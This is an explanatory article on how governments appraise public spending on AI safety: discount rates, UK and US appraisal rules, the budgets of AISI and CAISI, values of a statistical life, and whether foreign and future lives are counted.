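# Cost-benefit analysis of public spending on AI safety

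## How governments judge spending, and what AI safety spending is

Cost-benefit analysis compares a proposal's costs and benefits to society in money terms, including effects that have no market price, such as cleaner air or fewer deaths. Governments use it when deciding whether to build a railway, tighten a safety regulation or fund a research programme. It is usually part of an appraisal, the official assessment of a proposal's costs, benefits and risks before anyone commits money. Many governments publish appraisal rules that officials must follow when seeking public money.

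AI safety is a new area of spending for these rulebooks. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI systems, fund research on keeping them under control and help write technical standards. Some of the harms they hope to prevent, such as fraud and cyber attacks, are familiar. But much of the case for the spending rests on preventing a catastrophe, which would be unprecedented. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of a population or permanently destroys much of its income, with human extinction as the extreme case.

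A reduction in the risk of catastrophe is hard to appraise at nearly every step. Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is, or how much a given programme would reduce that likelihood. The loss may be decades away, so standard discounting shrinks its present value. It may also be so large that the incomes and growth forecasts used in the rest of the calculation would no longer hold.

### The basic sum

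A pound that arrives in ten years counts for less in an appraisal than a pound today. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the weight of future costs and benefits falls, and the present value of a future sum is what it is worth today after discounting. Suppose a scheme costs £100 million now and brings a benefit of £150 million in ten years, with inflation already taken out. At a discount rate of 3% the sum takes two lines:

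> Present value of benefits = £150m ÷ 1.03¹⁰ = £111.6m
>
> Net present value = £111.6m − £100m = £11.6m; benefit-cost ratio = £111.6m ÷ £100m = 1.12

Net present value (British officials write "net present social value") is the present value of benefits minus the present value of costs. The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of benefits divided by that of costs. Both measures show whether a scheme covers its costs, but they can rank schemes differently. A £1 million scheme with benefits worth £5 million has a much higher ratio than the scheme above but a smaller net gain.

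The ratio also depends on whether a harm is added to the costs or subtracted from the benefits, which HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* illustrates with carbon emissions. An AI testing programme, for example, might have benefits of £300 million and a public cost of £100 million, and also cost users £50 million by delaying useful products. Adding the £50 million to the costs gives a ratio of 300 to 150, or 2.0, while subtracting it from the benefits gives 250 to 100, or 2.5. The net present value is £150 million either way.

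UK officials leave some effects out of the sum because they cannot express them in money. HM Treasury gives national security as an example of something generally "unmonetisable", which matters for AI safety spending because the British government now presents its main AI safety body as a security body. Where officials cannot price the benefits, the Treasury allows them to use cost-effectiveness analysis instead, which puts only the costs in money and compares different ways of getting the same result. This method can show which of two testing laboratories would be cheaper to run, but not whether the country should have one.

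### Which rules are in force

The UK's rulebook is the Green Book, written by HM Treasury, the finance ministry. It sets out a procedure for finding the best way to meet objectives that ministers have chosen. Departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow it for any proposal that involves significant public spending, and they also use it in the impact assessments that accompany new regulations. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it too.

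HM Treasury revised *The Green Book* (2013) twice in 2026, according to the change log of the web page that has hosted the guidance since 2013. On 5 February it issued a rewritten edition, more than 40% shorter than the last according to its progress report on the reform, *Green Book Review 2025* (2026). On 28 October it updated the text for a new approach to discounting, which lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. A WDEZ news report had described the cut before the Budget. The economists Ben Groom and Mark Freeman had recommended the 3% rate in an independent review, and HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains their findings and the government's formal response.

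In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has two guides to cost-benefit analysis. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes, including public investment, and Circular A-4 covers regulation. The Biden administration replaced both on 9 November 2023, and the Trump administration has since undone both replacements.

In Executive Order 14192, President Trump ordered the OMB director to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and restore the version of 17 September 2003. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, a memorandum of 8 April 2025, OMB director Vought (2025) revoked the 2023 version of A-94 with immediate effect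 and reinstated the version of 29 October 1992. An American official appraising an AI programme in December 2026 therefore uses a 34-year-old text, in which the standard test is net present value.

Critics dispute how the administration made the change to A-4. In *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that tracks changes to federal websites, relays the objection that the federal Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of guidance on regulatory analysis, and that OMB had not called for any nearly ten months after the order. The objection bears on whether the restoration was lawful, but it has not stopped agencies from applying the restored guidance. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency told users of one of its models to replace the 2% discount rate from the 2023 guidance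 with the older rates of 7% and 3%.

Each year OMB also issues an appendix to A-94 with much lower discount rates, based on the interest on government bonds. The memorandum accompanying the current rates, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2026), restricts them to lease-purchase decisions and cost-effectiveness analysis, and rules them out for regulatory analysis and for cost-benefit analysis of public investment. An agency could therefore use these rates if it only compared the costs of different ways to test a model, but not if it tried to put a dollar value on the benefits of AI safety.

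In the US, which guidance applies also depends on who pays. A-94 covers a programme in which the government tests a model at its own expense, while A-4 covers a rule that makes the developer run the same test. In Britain the Green Book applies to both.

Elsewhere, the rules focus on new policy. The European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines require an impact assessment for initiatives likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. In Australia, an agency proposing a policy that would have more than a minor effect prepares an impact analysis that answers seven set questions, and the Office of Impact Analysis reviews it.

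### What a benefit-cost ratio may decide

The February 2026 edition of the Green Book came out of years of complaints from local leaders that British appraisal steered investment towards London and the south-east of England. The Treasury concluded that officials were relying too heavily on benefit-cost ratios. Its review found no conclusive evidence that the method itself favoured some regions, according to *The Green Book 2026*, an article by Webster (2026) for London's city government. Although the dispute was about places and transport links, the resulting rules apply to any proposal.

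There is now no minimum benefit-cost ratio, and officials may not reject a proposal because its ratio falls short of a chosen figure such as two. A proposal with a ratio below one may still be approved, since it may have large benefits that nobody can value in money, although HM Treasury insists that proposals with low ratios should face rigorous scrutiny. The new definition describes value for money as a "balanced judgement" that considers how well an option meets its objectives, its effects with and without a monetary value, its impact on the public finances, who gains and who loses, and the risks.

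This rule is generous to AI safety spending. A testing programme might cost £100 million and save banks and hospitals £40 million in cyber losses, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.4. Ministers could still approve it because they believe it also makes a catastrophe less likely. But the sponsor of any weak project can claim large benefits that cannot be priced. To guard against this, the Treasury uses a break-even analysis, whose result it calls the switching value. Officials work out how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the programme to cover its costs, here £60 million, and then explain whether the benefit is likely to be worth that much.

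Under the Green Book, officials may compare ratios only between options that serve the same objective. If ministers have decided to reduce the danger from AI-assisted cyber attacks, an official may compare the ratio for a government testing team with the ratio for a grant scheme, but may not compare either with the ratio for a flood barrier. An advocate who says that AI safety returns £40 for each pound and flood defence £4 is making a comparison that this rule does not allow, as is a sceptic who reverses the figures.

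The rule makes sense because ranking a flood barrier against an AI programme by benefit-cost ratio would reflect the quality of the data as much as the value of the projects. Engineers have long records of river levels and insurers have long records of flood claims, so the ratio for a flood barrier captures a fair part of what the barrier is worth. The ratio for an AI programme either leaves out the catastrophe, and most of the benefit with it, or includes it using a guessed probability.

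But the same taxes fund flood defence and AI safety. A government with a fixed budget gets the most benefit by funding the schemes with the highest benefit-cost ratios first. Even under a ban on comparing the two, ministers still choose between them when they divide up the budget, before the appraisal of individual projects begins. The Green Book also does not require the appraisal of a component to justify the larger scheme. HM Treasury gives the example of a railway's signalling system, whose appraisal need not show that the town needs a railway. The same rule could apply to a model-testing unit inside an approved national security programme.

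The ban probably does little harm as long as any ratio for AI safety depends so heavily on a guess. But it means that even a good departmental appraisal won't show whether Britain should move £50 million from flood barriers to AI testing.

### What the money buys

Most public money for AI safety goes to four kinds of work. Testing comes first in most governments' plans. Staff at a public institute probe a model, often before its release, to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Grants pay outside researchers, many working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Standards work produces agreed ways to measure and limit risk. Finally, detection and response means finding weaknesses or attacks and dealing with them.

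Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the first three. It reports more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before release and over £15 million in grants. One of its schemes offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. NIST's plans for CAISI include testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and examining leading Chinese models (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

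Almost all of this spending is at least one step away from a benefit that an appraiser could count. A test report prevents harm only if a developer fixes the model or a minister acts on the finding. The Green Book separates outputs, such as a report, from outcomes, such as fewer successful attacks, and asks officials for evidence on the links between them. Those links are short and well studied for a road, but for a model test they depend on the decisions of a private company, which in most cases is free to ignore the result.

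The latest British budgets come from the science department's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) and HM Treasury's pre-Budget announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period its new sums cover.

| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
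| UK AI Security Institute, additional | £120m | Not given | HM Treasury |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Not given | HM Treasury |
| UK National Cyber Shield | £60m | Not given | HM Treasury |
| UK centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | Not given | HM Treasury |
| US CAISI | $11m | Fiscal year 2026 | Gates and Szakal |
| US CAISI, requested | $28m | Fiscal year 2027 | Gates and Szakal |

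The £60 million a year was meant only to maintain AISI's existing operations. Over four years it comes to £240 million, about 0.4% of the science department's research budget and a sixth of what the department has planned for the Met Office, the national weather service. If the additional £120 million falls within the same four years, it raises the institute's funding by half.

American figures for CAISI's budget vary. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent by members of Congress to the appropriations committees, gives the same figure as part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole. NIST's budget office gives a figure of $11 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating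 budget at $15 million, which it considers far too low for the centre's duties. AISI has roughly $80 million a year, at least five times any of these figures.

The American figure for next year is undecided. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and negotiations continue, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A House committee has separately approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that sum was too small for the centre's responsibilities, proposed $100 million, and then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call reported that he conceded nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. His argument was about costs, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would also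 have estimated what the extra $80 million was likely to prevent.

Other countries spend on a smaller scale. Canada, for instance, launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

Any total for AI safety spending depends on what is included. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the British package of October 2026 at around £600 million, of which AISI's share is a fifth. The largest item is the biosecurity initiative, which includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and would also be useful in a natural epidemic. CAISI's budget has mixed purposes too, since NIST justifies the requested increase partly by the need to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. An appraiser should count all of these benefits, however the programme is labelled. An estimate of what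 governments spend to reduce catastrophic risk from AI should include only part of the money, and no official source reports that part separately.

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefits in the long run. This is an average for all public research, which brings benefits largely through new products and higher productivity, and it is not an estimate of disasters avoided. Applying it to AISI's £60 million would suggest net benefits of £480 million a year, but the true figure could be far higher or far lower.

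### Why companies do not buy enough of it

Before HM Treasury accepts a case for public money, officials have to explain why businesses, households and charities would not achieve the result by themselves. Economists usually point to a market failure, where buyers and sellers left alone produce an inefficient result. Several of the market failures on the Treasury's list apply to AI safety.

Much AI safety work produces what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be stopped from using. The Treasury's examples are national security and flood defences. A published method for finding dangerous abilities in a model helps every developer, and the company that paid for it cannot charge the others. A lower risk of an engineered pandemic also protects people who did not pay for it.

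AI development also has externalities, effects on people who are neither buyer nor seller. A developer that releases a dangerous model may lose customers and face lawsuits, but strangers bear most of the harm. Bankruptcy makes this worse because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. A company worth £500 billion therefore has the same financial reason to avoid a disaster costing £1 trillion as one costing £50 trillion.

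Customers and governments also have limited information. Customers cannot inspect a model for hidden dangers, and a developer knows more about its own system than any minister does. Companies may also fail to co-ordinate. Each might be willing to test for another three months if its rivals did the same, but none wants to be the only one to wait.

The market provides some safety, though these arguments show that it provides too little. Developers test their own models because customers want reliable products and scandals are expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of free model use. Under British appraisal rules, officials should separate a programme's additional effect from "deadweight", the results that would have happened anyway. If a public institute runs a test that the developer would have run just as well, taxpayers have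 paid for the company's testing and society is no safer.

A market failure does not always call for public spending. A government worried about externalities could instead make developers liable for harm or require them to pay for independent tests. The argument for spending is strongest for knowledge that anyone can copy, such as alignment research or open testing methods, because a rule that makes one company behave carefully does not fund discoveries that all companies can use. The argument is weaker for routine checks on a single company's product, which the company could reasonably pay for.

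Governments, like companies, have some reason to wait for others to pay for AI safety. British taxpayers pay for AISI's tests, but when those tests make a model safer, people benefit in every country where it is used.

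## Valuing lives saved and deciding whose lives count

Most of the benefit a government could claim for preventing an AI catastrophe is deaths avoided, so an appraisal has to put a money value on avoiding them. Officials have done this for decades when deciding whether to straighten a dangerous road or tighten a workplace rule. They start from what people will pay for a little more safety.

### From small risks to a price per life

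Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, one of them will die. If each would pay £250 to remove the hazard, the group would pay £2.5 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is the value of a statistical life, the money value of many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. It describes only how people trade money against small risks. Nobody in the group has agreed to die for £2.5 million, and most people would refuse to do so at any price.

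HM Treasury tells British officials to use the value of a prevented fatality whenever a proposal involves a risk to life, because leaving it out would value human safety at zero.

Economists estimate what people would pay for safety either by asking them or by watching what they do. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) starts from the fact that people trade money for safety when they choose jobs and buy products. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death and pays £250 a year more than a similar safe job, whoever takes it has accepted £250 for that risk. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on wage studies like this and European agencies mainly on surveys. Neither method is very reliable. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are,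 and dangerous jobs attract people who mind danger less than most. HM Treasury considers survey answers often biased or inconsistent and prefers good evidence from behaviour where it exists.

The Treasury refers officials to a Department for Transport data book for the British value. According to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, a transport minister put the figure at £1.14 million in 2000 prices and said it came from research on what people would pay for safer roads. The workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes its own value in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, most recently £2.264 million per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of that, £1.694 million is the human cost, and the rest covers items such as lost output, insurance and legal work.

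American officials use a much higher figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) puts Australia's value at A$5.9 million in 2025 dollars.

At $1.33 to the pound, the American figure is about £10.7 million, more than four times HSE's. Americans earn more than Britons, but nowhere near four times as much, so much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Some British academics also think the British figure is far too low. In a study reported by The London Economic, researchers called the value then in use, about £1.8 million, invalid and proposed £8.59 million.

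An official could count years of life instead. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year in perfect health. Green Book appraisals value a QALY at £70,000 (Little and MacLennan, 2026, *Health and Wellbeing Approaches*). If the average victim of a catastrophe lost 40 QALYs, each death would cost £2.8 million, which is close to the HSE figure. But NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund, has typically used a threshold of around £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which would value the same loss at £0.8 million to £1.2 million. Shulman and Thornley argue that such thresholds have no principled basis and that better estimates put a higher value on a year of life. A health service with a fixed budget has a reason to set a low threshold, because each treatment it approves displaces another. That reason does not apply to a new programme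 that competes with everything else the government might do.

### The illustrative programme

A hypothetical AI safety programme can show how much these choices matter. Its numbers are not estimates for any real programme. The government spends £100 million at the end of each year for ten years, £1 billion in total. The programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe in year 20 by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would kill 10% of the UK's 69 million people, and each life is valued at £2.5 million, a round figure slightly above HSE's.

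> Expected benefit = fall in probability × deaths if the catastrophe happens × value per life
>
> Expected lives saved = 0.0001 × 6.9 million = 690
>
> Expected benefit = 690 × £2.5m = £1,725m, before discounting

The figure of 690 lives saved is an average over possible futures. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the programme makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and in the remaining case it saves 6.9 million people. Nobody could check the figure afterwards, whereas a minister who pays for a safer road junction can check five years later whether fewer people are dying there.

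Calculating the benefit per resident gives the same total. Each resident's chance of dying in the catastrophe falls by a tenth of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. At £2.5 million per life, that reduction is worth £25 per resident, or £1,725 million across 69 million people. The programme costs each resident about £14.50 over the ten years. Discounting will narrow the gap between benefit and cost, because the payments come well before the benefit.

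This calculation leaves out injuries, lost income and smaller disasters, so it understates the benefit. It also leaves out any harm from slowing down useful AI, which would add to the cost.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to global disasters in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) examined the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny as an example of a practice they reject, counting the benefits to future generations and then comparing the result with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary spending. Those thresholds come from analysis that does not count future generations in this way, so a project that meets them only when future people are included has not met the standard for ordinary spending.

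Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis. They conclude that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.

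> Chance of at least one in 100 years = 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%
>
> Chance per decade, if it stays constant ≈ 1.85%
>
> An American's chance of dying in one this decade ≥ 5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%

The fraction is 5/9 because the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. Allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, the average risk is about 1%, which Shulman and Thornley estimate is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

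They then list measures against these dangers, including developing vaccine prototypes, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Together, these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume this spending would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

> Expected American lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
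>
> Value at $7m per life = $1.27 trillion
>
> Present value = $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion; benefit-cost ratio = 646 ÷ 400 = 1.6

Shulman and Thornley deliberately made several of these assumptions cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% is the highest discount rate then in official use. They also assume that all the costs fall at the start and all the benefit comes at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion, more than the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. Using that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, they estimate a benefit of about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

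The benefit depends on how far the risk falls, so the starting level of risk matters less than one might expect. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, but someone who puts the risk this decade at 0.2% would have to believe that the same measures remove half of it. Ord's figures are one expert's judgement about events that have never happened.

The death toll is also questionable. Ord's 10% for AI covers any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley count all of these events as killing at least 5 billion people, though some might leave most people alive, for instance under the permanent control of AI systems. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, although Shulman himself expects fewer deaths than the estimate behind this assumption. On the other hand, they leave out every catastrophe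 with fewer than 5 billion deaths, and engineered pandemics from which humanity would eventually recover.

The weakest premise is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and suggest that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they have no trial or past programme to support the estimate. On their cautious assumptions, costs would exceed benefits if the true cut were 0.06 points or less. With the higher value per life and the lower discount rate, the measures would still have to cut the risk by about 0.025 points to break even.

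For AI safety, how the $400 billion is divided matters as much. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion, or 3%, is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for preventing pandemics, which can also be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so the same calculation can't be done for AI.

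The AI measures could still pass a cost-benefit test on their own. Under the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is a modest requirement for a decade of work. But the benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 covers the whole list, so it is little help in judging whether the AI measures meet that requirement.

The ratio is also an average, and the next programme may do less good than the first. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped germ then destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. The same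 would happen if two AI programmes guarded against the same failure. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that total spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI was under $100 million a year. AISI alone now has a budget close to that, so some of the cheapest gains may already have been made.

The list also omits the cost of delaying useful technology. An earlier paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, partly accepts the objection that anyone who weighs only expected deaths will be too cautious, since people take risks to gain something. The objection has little force against grants for alignment research, but more against tests that delay a medical system by six months.

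Shulman and Thornley's central claim survives these objections. If the measures work as well as they suppose, the benefits to Americans alive today justify the cost, even without counting distant generations. But their claim that governments should spend far more depends on how well the measures work, which nobody has measured.

### When millions may die together

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from hazards that kill people one or a few at a time, and the same value may not apply when 6.9 million people could die in one event.

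The value of a statistical life probably does apply to catastrophic risk, as far as each person's own safety is concerned. A resident's chance of dying in the illustrative catastrophe falls by 1 in 100,000, and the value is meant for small changes like this. Someone who cares only about staying alive has no reason to pay more or less to avoid death in a catastrophe than to avoid an equally likely death on the road.

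People care about more than their own survival. A parent who dies in a road accident can usually expect their children to live and to grow up in a country with working schools and hospitals, so the price people put on their own road risk doesn't include losing their children or their society. HSE's financial costs also leave out these wider losses. They include what an employer spends on recruiting a replacement, which makes sense for one death in a factory but very little sense after the loss of a tenth of the workforce. The standard value is therefore likely to be too low for a catastrophe.

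The value of preventing a death may also depend on how the person would die. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have in the past recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They suggest also placing a higher value on preventing deaths from engineered pandemics and from the famine that could follow a nuclear war.

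Some critics think it is a mistake to value catastrophic losses by multiplication. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth. On this view, the harm grows without limit as the loss approaches everything, because the whole future is lost too. If the harm is infinite, any chance of it above zero outweighs any possible gain, and cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

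The first half of that argument is persuasive. Losing the last tenth of humanity would be worse than losing the first. But every AI policy leaves some chance of ruin, including a ban, which might leave the world without a tool it needed against a pandemic. If ruin counts as an infinite harm, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and an official cannot rank them or say when a safety budget is large enough. The argument also applies only to complete ruin, and a country could recover from losing 10% of its population, terrible as that would be.

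Posner's calculation shows how low the value assigned to a life can be. He examined a particle accelerator that, on some far-fetched theories, might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts should treat such claims, he took the value of the research and subtracted both the cost of building and running the machine and the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss. He valued the research at $250 million a year, a number he admitted to picking out of the air. He valued each life at $50,000, which he derived from what people will pay to avoid risks of very low probability.

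At that value per life, the 690 lives in the illustrative programme are worth about £26 million, against a cost of £1 billion. The figure is low because people may pay almost nothing to avoid a sufficiently remote danger. This could be a real preference, which an analysis based on willingness to pay should respect, or it could be inattention. Suppose someone would pay £25 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the same amount to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000. The first answer implies £250,000 per life and the second £2.5 million. This person is more likely to have missed the difference between two small numbers than to value life at both amounts. That is a good reason to use a value based on risks people understand, as the Treasury does, and to treat Posner's value as a sign that willingness to pay may be unreliable evidence when risks are remote.

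The table applies each value to the same programme. With the same estimated risk and no discounting, the programme's benefits comfortably exceed its £1 billion cost at one official value but fall short of it at another.

| Source of the value | Value per life | Benefit of saving 690 expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Posner, from remote risks | £0.04m | £26m |
| NICE threshold, 40 years | £0.8m to £1.2m | £552m to £828m |
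| HSE | £2.26m | £1,562m |
| Illustrative programme | £2.5m | £1,725m |
| Green Book QALY value, 40 years | £2.8m | £1,932m |
| Study reported by The London Economic | £8.59m | £5,927m |
| US Department of Transportation | £10.7m | £7,400m |

Willingness to pay is also limited by people's means when the risk is large. A person who would pay £25 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not pay £250,000 to avoid a 1 in 10 chance unless they had the money. At £2.5 million each, 6.9 million deaths come to £17.25 trillion, more than five years of British national income. The formula can use this figure because it multiplies it by a tiny change in probability, but the figure does not show what the country could pay to avoid a disaster that was certain to happen. The economist Charles Jones avoids this problem by modelling a society's whole trade-off between consumption and survival.

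### Residents only, or the world

AI systems cross borders easily, and a catastrophe severe enough to kill a tenth of Britain's population would probably kill people in many other countries. HM Treasury nevertheless limits appraisals to effects on UK society, which includes all UK residents but not visitors. The main exception is foreign aid, where officials include the costs and benefits to the country receiving it. If ministers used aid money to help another country's government test AI systems, officials could therefore count the lives saved there. They could not count lives saved in that country by AISI's own tests, even though those tests might save many more.

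The American position has changed twice in three years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, tells agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The reinstated Circular A-94 has a similar rule for spending programmes. The 2023 version of A-4 also normally based the main analysis on domestic effects, but it let agencies add effects on foreigners in certain circumstances, such as when this might encourage other countries to deal with a shared problem. The Biden administration had already included harm to other countries in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

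Whose lives are counted can affect the result more than any other input. If the illustrative catastrophe killed 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people, the programme would save an expected 82,000 lives, 690 of them in Britain. At £2.5 million per life, counting all of them instead of only those in Britain raises the benefit from £1.7 billion to £205 billion.

That total depends on using a British price for everyone. Poorer people can pay less for safety, so a strict calculation would put a lower price on their lives, which many people find repugnant. Little and MacLennan note that most of the available values come from Britain and other high-income countries, and that applying them worldwide is questionable. The choice of price hardly affects the conclusion in this case, since the worldwide benefit is still £20.5 billion at a tenth of the British price for everyone.

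A reasonable defence of the national rule is that British taxpayers provide the money and the government answers to them. A department that counted foreign and domestic benefits equally would find that most of its budget would do more good abroad. The rule works well for a hospital, whose patients mostly live nearby, but it fails for a good that every country shares.

Suppose ten countries the size of Britain face the same danger, and a £5 billion programme would cut the risk for all of them by the amount in the illustrative example. Each country would gain £1,725 million, so all ten would reject the programme if each compared the full cost with only its own benefit. If they split the cost equally, each would pay £500 million and gain more than three times as much. But each country would do better still if the other nine paid and it contributed nothing, which is the free-rider problem.

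Shulman and Thornley give an American version, in which a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points costs too much for the United States alone but would be worth funding for a coalition of countries. They see the shared benefit as a reason for the United States to ask other countries for money. A government that reports foreign benefits separately, as the restored American guidance requires, has the figures it would need for that negotiation.

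National self-interest would also justify far more spending by the United States than by Britain. The United States has nearly five times as many people and uses a value per life more than four times as high, so the same reduction in risk is worth roughly 20 times as much in an American appraisal. Yet CAISI's budget is a small fraction of AISI's. Other American public bodies also pay for AI safety, and nobody knows whether an extra dollar for CAISI would reduce risk as much as an extra pound for AISI. Still, counting only American lives cannot explain why CAISI's budget is so small.

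### People who may never be born

An appraisal can include future people when a policy affects how well they live. A nuclear waste store protects residents who do not yet exist, and the Treasury allows longer appraisal periods for such projects. Extinction is different because it would prevent those people from existing at all. They cannot answer a survey or take a safer job for less pay, so a method based on willingness to pay gives their lives no value of their own.

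If future lives counted, they would soon dominate the estimated benefits. A programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,200 expected lives among people now living. If avoiding extinction meant that humanity lasted another 1,000 years, with 130 million births a year, the programme would also add 130,000 expected future lives. Over 100,000 years, it would add 13 million. At £2.5 million each and with no discounting, those 13 million lives would be worth £32.5 trillion, roughly ten times Britain's yearly national income.

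Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a leading moral priority. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the far future. Shulman and Thornley set out the three premises this argument requires: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will on average be good, and a future containing more good lives is better, other things being equal.

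Many people reject the third premise on the grounds that someone who is never born does not miss being alive, so an empty future is worse for nobody. But most people also think it wrong to create a child who is certain to have a short life of agony, which means they already count the interests of a possible person. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why a possible person's misery should count heavily and their happiness not at all.

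Another reply is that future lives have value, but there may be far fewer of them than the largest estimates assume. If civilisation faced a 17% risk of destruction in every century, it could expect to last about six more centuries, and a programme that removed one danger would mostly leave people exposed to the next. The largest estimates assume that the danger passes and humanity is then safe for a long time. Anyone who relies on them while believing the current risk is high therefore has to explain why it would fall.

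Shulman and Thornley's main objection is that a government that took the argument seriously would accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. They also say there are clear moral objections to imposing it.

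This is surely right as a prediction about politics, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave future people out of the calculation. The voters whose consent is in question save money when future people count for nothing, and what they will tolerate doesn't determine what is at stake. The policy they would reject is also the most extreme one, and a government could give future lives some weight while stopping well short of underground colonies. However, there is no agreed way to choose that weight, and the totals are so large that even a small weight can dominate the result.

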